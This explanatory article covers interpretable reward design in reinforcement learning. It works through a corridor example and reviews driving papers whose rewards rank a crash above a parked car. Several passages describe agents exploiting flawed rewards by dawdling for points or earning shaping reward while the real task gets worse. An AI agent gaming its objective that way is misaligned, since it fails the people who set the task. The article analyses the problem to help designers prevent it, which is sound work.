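# Interpretable Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning

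## What a reward function says and when people can understand it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. Engineers often write it by hand. In other cases they fit a model to people's judgements and use its output as the reward. The reward function defines the task, since training uses no other measure of success.

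An interpretable reward function is, roughly, one that people can understand. Devidze's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes interpretability as how easily humans can understand and diagnose the function that guides an agent. The thesis considers its practical use for teachers who set tasks in educational games, engineers who debug robots, and defenders who need to check that an attacker has not tampered with a reward. Researchers broadly agree on this rough meaning but use the phrase in at least four senses, and a reward function can be easy to interpret in one sense but hard to interpret in another.

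Understanding a reward function is also different from understanding an agent. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers into three groups by what they try to explain: the agent's general rule of behaviour, a particular sequence of its actions, or a single choice. The reward function is not a separate category. Yet a person can examine what a reward function favours before any agent exists, when mistakes are still easy to correct.

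### States, actions and returns

At any moment the environment is in some state, such as the agent's cell in a maze or the position on a chess board. The agent takes an action, such as a move, and the environment enters a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. For each state, the policy gives either one action or a probability for each possible action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish.

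Single rewards matter less than their sum, which the field calls the return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the return of a trajectory τ as

G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, s_T)

where R is the reward function, s a state and a an action. Each reward depends on where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up. Because chance may enter at any point, a learning algorithm tries to raise the expected return, the average of G over all the trajectories that a policy might produce. Expected return puts every possible policy in an order, and the policies at the top of that order are the optimal ones.

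Many formulations also discount. They multiply a reward that lies t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end, but it can change which behaviour is best. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between two two-step loops. The first loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, while the second gives 0 and then 2. Their discounted rewards are 1 and 2γ, so the first loop is better when γ is below 0.5 and the second when it is above. Discounting can have a large effect even when γ is close to 1. For a self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second, Knox calculates that γ = 0.99 reduces a reward 23 seconds away to a tenth of its value, and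 one 46 seconds away to a hundredth.

A reward function that is zero almost everywhere is sparse. The usual example is chess, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. A dense reward function gives a nonzero number at most steps. Sparse rewards are easy to write but can be very slow to learn from, since the agent may act for a long time before it gets any reward, and must then work out which of its actions earned it. Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues noted in *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) that in the worst case the slowdown grows exponentially with the length of the delay before the reward.

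The base reward is the part of a reward function that is meant to state the objective. Designers also add shaping terms, which are hints meant only to speed up learning, and the agent receives the sum of the two. One reward function in the driving papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed penalized lane changes. Few passengers care about the number of lane changes as such. The penalty is a proxy for smooth driving, and it would also discourage a car from moving over to avoid an unpredictable pedestrian. Telling the two kinds of term apart takes judgement when nobody has written the objective down separately, which Knox and colleagues concede is normal in driving. A penalty for hard braking, for example, might reflect what passengers want, or it might be a hint about how to drive.

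### Two rewards for one corridor

A small version of an example in Knox's slides shows why the sum of rewards deserves more attention than the individual rewards. An agent starts at the left end of a corridor of five cells, and the goal is four steps away at the right end. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, there is no discounting, and the designer wants the agent to arrive as soon as possible.

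One candidate, the time rule, gives −1 for every step. Another, the approach rule, gives +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. Two agents start four steps from the goal. The direct agent walks straight there. The dawdler takes one step forward and one step back before walking to the goal, so it takes six steps, five of them towards the goal.

Under the time rule, the direct agent earns −4 and the dawdler −6. The return is the negative of the time taken, so the faster agent scores higher. Under the approach rule, the direct agent earns 4 and the dawdler 5. Each further step back carries no penalty and allows another rewarded step forward, so ten detours earn 14, and an agent that shuttled back and forth forever would outscore every agent that arrives. Knox asks his audience whether an agent that maximises this return will ever finish, and the answer is no.

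The fault in the approach rule appears only when one adds up the rewards over a whole trajectory. At any single step, the rule looks better than the time rule because it refers to the goal and rewards progress, while the time rule penalizes good and bad moves alike.

Discounting does not reliably remove the incentive to delay. An agent in the last cell before the goal earns 1 by finishing immediately. If it steps back, returns and then finishes, it earns 0 + γ + γ², where γ is the discount factor. This total exceeds 1 whenever γ is above about 0.62, and reaches 1.71 at γ = 0.9. The same reward rule can therefore favour either finishing promptly or delaying, and a reader who isn't given the discount factor cannot tell which. The rule for ending the episode matters in the same way. Knox and colleagues treat the omission of either from a research paper as a warning sign about its reward design.

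Two more rules for the same corridor are useful for comparison. One, also from Knox's slides, penalizes every step that is not towards the goal. The other is a sparse reward, given only for reaching the goal.

| Rule (no discounting) | Direct agent | Dawdler | What the return counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every step | −4 | −6 | Time taken, with a minus sign |
| +1 for a step towards the goal, 0 otherwise | 4 | 5 | Steps towards the goal |
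| 0 for a step towards the goal, −1 otherwise | 0 | −1 | Wrong steps, with a minus sign |
| +1 on arrival, 0 otherwise | 1 | 1 | Whether the agent arrived |

The arrival rule is the simplest to describe, but without discounting it gives both agents the same return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the direct agent earns 0.729 and the dawdler 0.590.

### Why many reward functions favour the same behaviour

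A designer who knows which behaviour should rank highest can still choose from many sets of reward values. Multiplying every reward by ten does not change the ranking of policies. Adding the same constant to every reward preserves the ranking in some tasks but changes it in others. If the designer adds 2 to the reward for each step under the time rule, the agent earns +1 for every step it stays in the corridor, so the best policy is never to leave. Knox's condition for safely adding a constant is that all trajectories from a given state have the same length, which excludes most tasks that end at a goal.

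Other changes are harder to see. Every route that reaches the goal has exactly four more steps forward than back. The approach rule, which gives +1 for each step forward, therefore gives each completed route four more points than a retreat rule that gives +1 for each step away from the goal and nothing for steps towards it. The direct agent gets 4 under the approach rule and 0 under the retreat rule, while the dawdler gets 5 and 1. The two rules rank all completed routes identically, even though they seem to encourage opposite behaviour.

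The retreat rule differs from the approach rule by potential shaping, which assigns a score to each state, here its distance to the goal, and adds the change in that score to each reward. Over a trajectory, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving an amount that depends on the starting state, which the agent does not choose.

Theorists have worked out how much reward functions can differ without changing what an agent does. The Boltzmann-rational agent, a standard model of behaviour, picks better actions more often than worse ones but does not always pick the best. According to a theorem in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two reward functions give such an agent the same policy in a fixed environment if and only if they differ by potential shaping and by a redistribution of reward among possible next states that leaves the average reward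 unchanged. If one knows only which actions are optimal, even more reward functions fit. For example, a reward that is always zero makes all actions equally good, so every policy is optimal under it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) credits this point to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and excludes the case by assuming that an observed agent takes all the optimal actions and no others.

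A designer who knows which behaviour should be optimal therefore still has to choose among reward functions with the same optimal policies. Agents learn faster from some of these functions, and some are easier for people to read. Devidze and colleagues start from this point and ask what a designer should want from a reward function besides the policy it produces.

### Four senses of "interpretable"

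Their answer includes sparseness, which they use "as a proxy for ease of interpretability". They measure it by counting the states in which at least one action has a nonzero reward. The fewer such states there are, the sparser the function, so a reader has fewer entries to check and a teacher has fewer to explain to a pupil.

Counting nonzero rewards fails as a definition of interpretability in the corridor example. The time rule gets the worst possible score because it is nonzero in every state short of the goal, yet anyone can understand it. The approach rule gets the same score, so the count doesn't distinguish a rule that works from one that rewards dawdling. A rule that rewards dawdling can even score better. In a corridor of a hundred cells, for example, a rule could give +1 for entering a checkpoint halfway along and +1 for reaching the goal. It scores well because only three of the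 nearly two hundred possible moves carry a reward, but the best policy is to step in and out of the checkpoint for ever.

To prevent this, Devidze and colleagues impose a requirement separate from sparseness, called invariance: any policy that is optimal for the new reward must also be optimal for the original one. A table in Devidze's thesis lists hand-made rewards for subgoals as interpretable but not invariant, so in this usage a reward can be interpretable and still lead the agent astray. The later framework in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Devidze and two co-authors, drops the fixed count and treats interpretability as a constraint on the reward's structure, chosen for each application.

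*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) defines interpretability entirely by the structure of the reward. It calls a reward intrinsically interpretable if it is, "loosely speaking, human-readable", and ensures this by restricting the reward to a binary tree. Each branching point tests whether one number describing the state or action reaches a threshold, and the results lead to a leaf that holds the reward. A trajectory's return can then be easily calculated by multiplying the number of steps spent in each leaf by that leaf's reward and adding up the products. Rewards learned from human preferences had until then mostly been neural networks, which don't allow the return to be broken down this way.

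Both corridor rules pass this test easily. The time rule is a tree with a single leaf, worth −1. The approach rule is a tree with one question, whether the step is towards the goal, and two leaves, worth 1 and 0. Under the approach rule, the dawdler receives 1 for each of five steps and 0 for the other, for a total of 5. A reader can therefore explain every point that a given trajectory received. But the tree alone isn't enough to find the trajectory with the highest total, because that depends on which combinations of steps the environment allows, and the tree contains no information about that. Bewley and Lecue also cap the number of leaves, and a tree with thousands of them would be too large for people to understand in practice.

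Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, make use of the freedom described above. If many reward functions are equivalent, a person who wants to understand one of them may as well look at the simplest. In symbols, they replace a reward r by

r′ = the r̂ with the lowest J(r̂), among all r̂ equivalent to r

where J is a numerical cost that stands for difficulty of reading. They try two kinds of cost. One is low when rewards are mostly near zero; the other is low when the reward changes little from one step to the next. The second kind gives the time rule a perfect score, since its reward never changes at all, and so recognises as simple a dense reward that a count of nonzero entries would reject. Jenner and Gleave say openly that no single cost captures interpretability. Each of theirs describes a condition that is enough to make a reward readable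 but that a readable reward need not meet.

Unlike the others, their definition accounts for rewards that are hard to read even though their objective is simple. In a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at a single goal square, they added shaping based on the distance to the goal. This left the favoured behaviour unchanged but made the map of rewards much harder to understand. Their method, which they also apply to learned rewards, recovered something close to the original map.

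The same idea gives a mixed result on the approach rule, which has four moves with a nonzero reward. The equivalent retreat rule has three, so it counts as simpler, and it makes the fault obvious. The fault is less obvious in another equivalent rule that also has three, which rewards every step forward except the last one, into the goal. The cost function scores these two rules equally, so the reader could see either one. Jenner and Gleave propose to compute a simplest version for each cost function and show the user all of them. This seems the right response, though the user still has to do part of the interpretation.

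Knox advises designers to make the return interpretable, rather than the reward, meaning that the total should equal a quantity people already understand. He gives two common examples. If the reward is −1 per step until the goal, the expected return is the negative of the average time to the goal. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. In both cases, one can state the task in a sentence without mentioning rewards.

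This exercise reveals the fault in the approach rule without any arithmetic. The return is the number of steps towards the goal, so the task is to take as many of those steps as possible, and nobody given that description would expect the agent to hurry. Knox and colleagues do most of their analysis of driving on whole trajectories for a similar reason. They judged, subjectively by their own account, that the consequences of a trajectory's score are easier to work out than those of a reward for each step.

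A readable return is also the hardest of the four to achieve. Discounting usually makes the return hard to read. Under the arrival rule with γ = 0.9, the direct agent comes out ahead with 0.729, but nobody has a feel for what that number means. This is one of Knox's reasons for not discounting tasks that end, at least in the problem statement; the learning algorithm may still discount internally. Tasks with several objectives are harder still. A good drive involves progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel and passenger comfort, and a weighted sum of these is not a familiar quantity unless they share a unit. Knox and colleagues suggest money, which would make the total readable but require the designer to put an explicit monetary value on a collision.

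### Reading the formula and knowing what it favours

The four senses involve three questions that are easy to confuse. They are whether a person can read the formula, whether its terms name things people care about, and whether a person can tell which behaviour the total favours. Sparse rewards and small trees make the formula easier to read, while a readable return is meant to show which behaviour the total favours. Simplification makes the formula easier to read without changing the favoured behaviour, but whether the reader then understands that behaviour depends on which version is shown.

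The answers vary independently. The approach rule is easy to read and rewards something people care about, progress towards the goal, but most readers would still guess wrongly about the behaviour it favours. The lane-change penalty is just as easy to read, but it penalises something that matters only as a means, and nobody can tell how it affects a car's driving without weighing it against all the other terms. Jenner and Gleave also tested a grid in which they had shaped the goal reward with random scores. The resulting map is baffling and its numbers correspond to nothing in the task, but someone who knows how they made it knows that it favours exactly the same policies as the plain goal reward.

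The last of the three questions matters most for safety, but inspecting the formula settles it least often. Part of the reason is that outcomes are uncertain. In another of Knox's examples, a successful drive earns 10, a car that stays parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50. Each number is clear, and their order matches what people want. But a policy that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once in ten has an expected return of 4, which is higher than the return for staying parked. Few people would see from the three numbers that this reward favors driving whenever the chance of success is above five in six.

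The environment also matters. The rule that gives a penalty of 1 for every step not towards the goal favours the direct route in the corridor, and its return is easy to describe as the number of wrong steps. But the designer has to know in advance which steps are right. Knox asks what happens if someone moves the goal, or if the designer was mistaken about the way there. Suppose the goal is now at the left end and the start at the right, but the rule still exempts only steps to the right. Each correct step then gets a penalty of 1, while an agent that pushes against the right-hand wall for ever gets no penalty. The time rule needs no change, because it measures only how long the agent takes.

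## The case for rewarding only the outcome

The time rule still works when the goal moves because it contains no advice about the route. Many researchers treat leaving out such advice as a general principle. In the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig advise designers to score an agent by what they want to happen in the environment rather than by how they think it should behave. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give nearly the same advice in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Knox shortens it to a rule: "Specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

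Designers can still use what they know about the task. Sutton and Barto suggest putting such knowledge into the agent's initial policy or its initial value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each state. For example, a designer who believes the goal lies to the right can start the agent with a tendency to go right. If the belief is wrong, experience will correct the tendency because the reward still depends on reaching the goal, but experience cannot correct a mistake in the reward itself.

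Real outcomes can conflict with each other too. A reward that counts fuel as well as collisions could discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, which seems like the same fault that a penalty for changing lanes has. Knox and colleagues answer that people do care about fuel, so if the weights are right, any trade between fuel and safety raises the total of what they care about. Avoiding a collision would outweigh the fuel many times over. With a lane-change penalty, however, an agent can improve its score on that term while the drive gets worse in every respect that matters.

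### What it means for a reward to be aligned

Knox calls a reward function perfectly aligned if it ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, in the same order as the human stakeholder. A gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a policy produces one whenever chance affects the outcome. His rewards of 10 for a successful drive, 0 for a parked car and −50 for a crash don't meet this definition, because they rank the outcomes correctly but not the gambles. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) uses a looser definition, which only requires the reward function to rank trajectories in the same order as the stakeholder.

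Knox assumes that the stakeholder has such an order. But driving has many stakeholders, including passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, and Knox and colleagues accept that the right weight for each may differ between regions and even between uses of the same car. A reward function that fits also doesn't always exist. Skalse and Abate found in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that rewards that give a single number for each step cannot express most tasks with several separate objectives, or most tasks that aim to limit risk as well as raise the average.

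The definition doesn't involve learning, so anyone can test a reward before training an agent. They can pick two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, calculate the return of each, and check that the better outcome has the higher return.

### A crash and a parked car

Knox and colleagues ran this test on reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications, including every one they could find from the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and arbitrarily chose ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

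The test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return.

The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator used in several of the other studies, shows how this can happen. Its reward function gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points when the car moves completely into the wrong lane. The worst possible collision damage subtracts only 0.00002, the same as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway in the wrong lane earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while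 the parked car earns 0.

The table gives estimates for five of the nine reward functions.

| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (the CARLA paper) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City streets with traffic lights | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Intersection with a clear view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

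Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds, but they expect other reasonable assumptions to leave the order unchanged. One of the seven failures comes from a racing video game, and they ask readers not to judge it by real-world safety standards. Without it, the count is six out of eight.

Arrival scores highest in every row, so an agent able to avoid the crash would do so. The wrong order matters when the agent cannot yet drive safely, because setting off then still has a higher return than not setting off.

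### From a reward to kilometres per collision

Two of the nine reward functions rank the parked car above the crash. To find out how much risk these two would accept, Knox and colleagues calculate an indifference point. This is the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Solving for p gives

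p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(arrival) − G(crash))

The intersection reward subtracts 0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and it adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about four seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that never moves runs into the 20-second limit after 100 steps and returns −1. The indifference point is therefore

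p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

This is about five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing covers roughly 20 metres and each crash about 10, which makes about 110 metres per collision. The reward therefore favours driving over staying parked for any car that averages more than that.

LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, has the most cautious of the nine rewards, with an indifference point of 1.02 kilometres per collision. (Knox and colleagues print a return of −515.71 for its crash, but their formula gives about −2,342, which agrees with their value of p.) Knox and colleagues compare the indifference points with estimates of crashes reported to the police in the United States. Their least demanding benchmark is a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose risk they put at 37 times that of a sober driver of the same age. Under the LeTS-Drive reward, a car that crashed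 2,000 times as often as that drunk driver would still be acceptable.

The factor of 2,000 is rough. The LeTS-Drive penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, and Knox and colleagues assumed a crash at about 1.35 metres per second, which is walking pace. If the crash happened at 10 metres per second and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise to about 45 kilometres per collision and the factor would fall to about 45. Police reports also leave out many minor bumps that a simulator would count as collisions. Even so, the threshold is still well below a standard that the law already treats as unacceptable.

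The drunk teenager averages roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. By the same calculation, setting the intersection reward's threshold there would require raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000. A penalty that large might not reach the agent intact, because some learning algorithms clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox warns against relying on a penalty of 1,000,000 for a collision beside a reward of 1 for arrival. If the range runs from −1 to 1, that penalty shrinks to 1, the same size as the reward for arrival.

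### Hints inside the driving rewards

Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications used shaping terms, four did not, and two were arguable. These terms encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, steer straight, keep their distance from other vehicles or leave the turn signal off. One reward function for motorway driving gave 0.5 points for each vehicle overtaken and subtracted 10 for a collision, so twenty overtakes offset one crash, before any deduction for changing lanes.

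Eight of these 13 publications were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated its shaping terms from its base reward or discussed whether the shaping might change which policy was best. Only two acknowledged using shaping. One of them, the racing study, reported that its cars did not find the best line around the track, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay in the middle. Only three of the eight reported the return of their trained policies. When a car from one of the other five studies crashed often, readers could not tell whether the algorithm had failed to learn or had learned what the reward favoured.

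Of the nine closely studied rewards that could be tested, only the two without shaping ranked the parked car above the crash. This fits the argument for rewarding outcomes, but nine cases are few, and shaping may not be the main cause of the seven failures. The CARLA reward fails because it gives so many points per metre, and passengers do want progress towards the destination. Both rewards that pass penalise time and give no points along the way.

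A reward without hints can also be incomplete. Knox and colleagues list eight things a driving reward should cover. By their judgement, which they admit is subjective, all ten rewards miss at least one. The intersection reward covers time, collisions and arrival, but not passenger comfort.

Trial and error may explain much of this. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights until the trained car drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training length used during tuning, and later experiments with expert designers support this concern. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping function, and for revising the base reward when watching the agent changes the designer's idea of what counts as success.

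Rewards learned from people can also contain hints. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that people giving feedback often judge how well an agent is going about a task, while the learning method assumes they are judging something else. The learned reward then encodes how to reach the goal instead of the goal itself. In a 2024 study that the paper discusses, Knox and co-authors looked at rewards that score each action against the best one available. An exact reward of this kind preserves the best policies, but agents trained on approximations of it did poorly in a set of episodic tasks.

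### A procedure for designing from outcomes

Knox says the field has no established best practices for reward design. He sketches a four-step procedure in which the designer picks the simplest set of outcome variables that separates success from failure, combines them in a weighted sum, adjusts the weights until the reward ranks outcomes and gambles as the designer does, and evaluates the result. Shi and Knox work out the first three steps in detail.

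The designer begins by asking why each stated aim matters. People avoid traffic and roadworks to save time, avoid tolls to save money, and drive smoothly to spare passengers discomfort. The designer repeats the question until the answers lead to nothing more basic, then looks for a way to measure each aim, such as trip duration in seconds or cost in dollars.

Finding a good measure can be hard even when the aim is obvious. Knox and colleagues tried to define progress as the share of the route completed. That measure gives the same score to a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though Knox and colleagues much prefer the second. Shi and Knox's own examples include peak acceleration as the measure for collisions, but braking hard to prevent a crash also produces a spike in acceleration.

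Next, the designer narrows down the list, since each variable takes effort to measure and many overlap. Shi and Knox draw a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects. They treat a variable as covered if the designer selects it, or if it has direct causes in the graph and all of them are covered. A standard algorithm finds the selection that takes the least effort to measure and covers everything the designer wants to account for.

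This step can bring hints back in. Suppose a graph lists speed and following distance as the only causes of collisions, and the two together are easier to measure than collisions. The algorithm would select them instead of collisions, and the car would earn reward for keeping its distance, one of the hints Knox and colleagues objected to. Shi and Knox intend the graph to contain only measures of outcomes, which should exclude following distance. But they also advise designers to substitute an earlier cause when the outcome can't be observed during training.

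The return of a trajectory is then a weighted sum,

G = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the value of one outcome variable over the whole trajectory and each w is its weight. To find the weights, Shi and Knox ask a person to choose between invented trajectories. With time and money as the two variables, for instance, the first question might be whether the person would rather arrive ten minutes sooner or save $5. Someone who chooses the ten minutes values a minute at more than 50 cents, and the next question could set ten minutes against $10. The method picks each question to remove a large share of the weights that remain possible, so the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of variables.

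Answers cannot contradict each other, because each question concerns something that earlier answers left open. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also means that a careless answer goes unnoticed and every later question refines the wrong range. They cover only the process and the theory, so it is not yet known how well people answer such questions about crashes.

A weighted sum does not suit every objective. If success means arriving without a collision, no amount of progress should make up for a crash. Knox still recommends trying hard to make a linear reward work before choosing anything more complicated. A designer who uses money as the common unit can take some of the figures from governments, such as the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life in 2020.

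The designer puts any shaping terms in a separate function and plots two curves during training, one for the base return and one for the return with shaping included. If the second rises while the first falls, the agent is earning shaping reward at the expense of the task. In the corridor, with the time rule as the base reward and the approach rule as a strong enough shaping term, the plot would show at once that an agent was dawdling. If the designer had mixed the two kinds of term together, there would be only one curve, and it would rise even as the agent got worse at the task.

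### Putting the objective on record

A written statement of the objective lets outsiders make the same comparison. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a standard document for this purpose. Its six sections cover basic details of the system, the intent behind the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, the implementation, the evaluation and the plans for maintenance.

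The section on intent asks developers to list the measures in the reward and explain why they chose them. It also asks for measures they used to tune the system but left out of the reward, and any they monitor without rewarding, such as differences in performance between demographic groups. Developers must describe known cases of reward hacking in their field and how the system avoids them. The implementation section asks whether the reward rests on a well-defined measure or encourages a specific behaviour, and how the developers set the scale of each term. Answers to these questions would have given Knox and colleagues much of the information they had to obtain through correspondence.

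Unlike model cards, an older form of documentation that describes a model at one moment, Reward Reports include a changelog. Gilbert and colleagues argue that the record has to be kept up to date because a deployed system changes its surroundings and its developers keep retraining it. They prepared an example for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through user feedback. In it they asked, among other things, which measures Meta used to judge performance, how often it would retrain the model, what output would lead it to take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its public operation. The example shows that the format can be applied to a real product, but Gilbert and colleagues don't test whether keeping such a report prevents failures. In research on driving, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little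 emphasis on the design of rewards.

European law now requires part of this information. The EU's AI Act, still a draft when Gilbert and colleagues wrote, was adopted in 2024. It requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation, which under Annex IV includes "what the system is designed to optimise for". Annex XI sets a similar requirement for providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind chatbots, which has applied since 2 August 2025. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The phrase in Annex IV doesn't mention reward functions or shaping terms, so a provider could describe the objective in general terms and leave out the shaping terms, which is where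 the driving papers were weakest.

### When an outcome reward gives the agent nothing to learn from

The most serious objection is that sparse rewards can be too slow to learn from, since an agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the goal. Knox and colleagues raise a second objection, about driving, to their own test. If the penalty for a collision is realistic, an algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is too dangerous and settle on never moving.

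Raising the crash penalty in the intersection reward to 180,000 shows the difficulty. A beginner that crashes on one crossing in ten then has an expected return of about −18,000, while a parked car has −1. Parking is the right choice for the beginner, but a car that stays parked gets no practice at crossing and never improves. The smaller penalties in the published rewards at least kept the cars moving.

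Knox and colleagues reply that leniency belongs in the training method. How lenient a penalty must be depends on how well the car currently drives, so it would have to change as the car improves, whereas the task stays the same. They propose fixing the base reward at the level of risk people would accept on real roads and adding a temporary shaping term that makes the collision penalty small at first, then raises it in stages to the level set by the base reward. Once the shaping ends, the best policies are those of the base reward. They also suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that the agent has some successes to learn from.

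Both suggestions are plausible, but Knox and colleagues had not shown that they work for driving. They leave it to future research to show that an agent can learn from a reward that passes their tests. Knox concedes in his slides that rewards far in the future are harder to use than demonstrations or human preferences, though he expects agents with a well-specified reward to perform better eventually. Shi and Knox allow extra shaping terms when the chosen outcome variables give too weak a signal. Even the strongest advocates of rewarding outcomes therefore accept some shaping, provided that designers keep it separate and can argue that it does no harm. Knox counts a few shaping methods as safe under stated assumptions, but adds that researchers still disagree about whether to use them.

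## The case for rewards designed to teach

Advocates of outcome rewards accept shaping as a concession to agents that learn slowly, but other researchers design rewards for such agents from the start. They see a reward as a training signal that designers should judge by the behaviour a real agent, with limited time and foresight, learns from it. In their view, the reward need not state the objective, or even resemble it, as long as the designer has written the objective down elsewhere.

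### Why a late reward teaches slowly

As Devidze explains, an agent keeps acting at random until it finds some reward. In the five-cell corridor, an agent that steps left or right at random, and wastes a step whenever it walks into the left-hand wall, needs 20 steps on average to reach the goal four steps away. The average grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a goal a hundred steps away takes about 10,100 steps.

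The first arrival then teaches the agent very little. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return from taking action a in state s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions b available there, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose all estimates start at zero and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The first arrival raises only the estimate for the last step. If the agent walks straight to the goal from then on, each trip raises the estimate one cell further back, so the estimate for the first step doesn't change until the fourth trip. With the approach rule, which gives +1 for every step forward, that estimate rises as soon as the agent takes the step. But the rule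 also rewards dawdling, so a designer who wants faster learning needs a reward that doesn't also teach the wrong behavior.

### Keeping success apart from reward

Much of the theory treats a reward function as a statement of the designer's preferences. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), for example, a reward fits a designer's goal only if the designer prefers one policy to another exactly when the first has the higher expected return in the long run. Singh, Lewis and Barto did not impose this requirement in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009).

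They took their lead from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but animals also find food, play and exploration rewarding, probably because these helped their ancestors to reproduce. In the same way, Singh and colleagues use one function to measure success and another to drive learning. The fitness function F scores an agent's whole history, while the reward function r supplies the numbers that the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is

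r* = the r with the highest average F(h), among all r in a given set

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn at random from those the designer cares about. The agent is part of the definition, so a reward that is optimal for one learning algorithm may be a poor choice for another. In a longer article, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe rewards as "abstract signals whose source and meaning are irrelevant to RL theory and algorithms".

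### The hungry and thirsty agent

The Hungry-Thirsty task, from the 2009 paper, takes place on a six-by-six grid that barriers divide into four areas joined by gaps. One corner holds food and another holds water, and these corners change from one agent's lifetime to the next. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step and adds a point of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent knows its position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. It has 75,000 steps to learn everything else, including where the food and water are.

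The obvious reward is fitness itself, with a positive number for each step without hunger and zero otherwise. Singh and colleagues searched 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned values between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They simulated many lifetimes for each function, using the best learning settings they could find for it, and averaged the fitness. The obvious reward did very poorly. Many others beat even the best reward that depended on hunger alone. The winner was this one:

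| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Part of this reward's advantage probably comes from its negative values. The agent's estimates of how good each action is start close to zero. A small penalty for every step the agent spends hungry pushes the estimates for tried actions below zero, so the agent explores the untried ones, which now look better. Singh and colleagues suggest that the obvious reward failed because it has no negative values and so cannot encourage exploration in this way.

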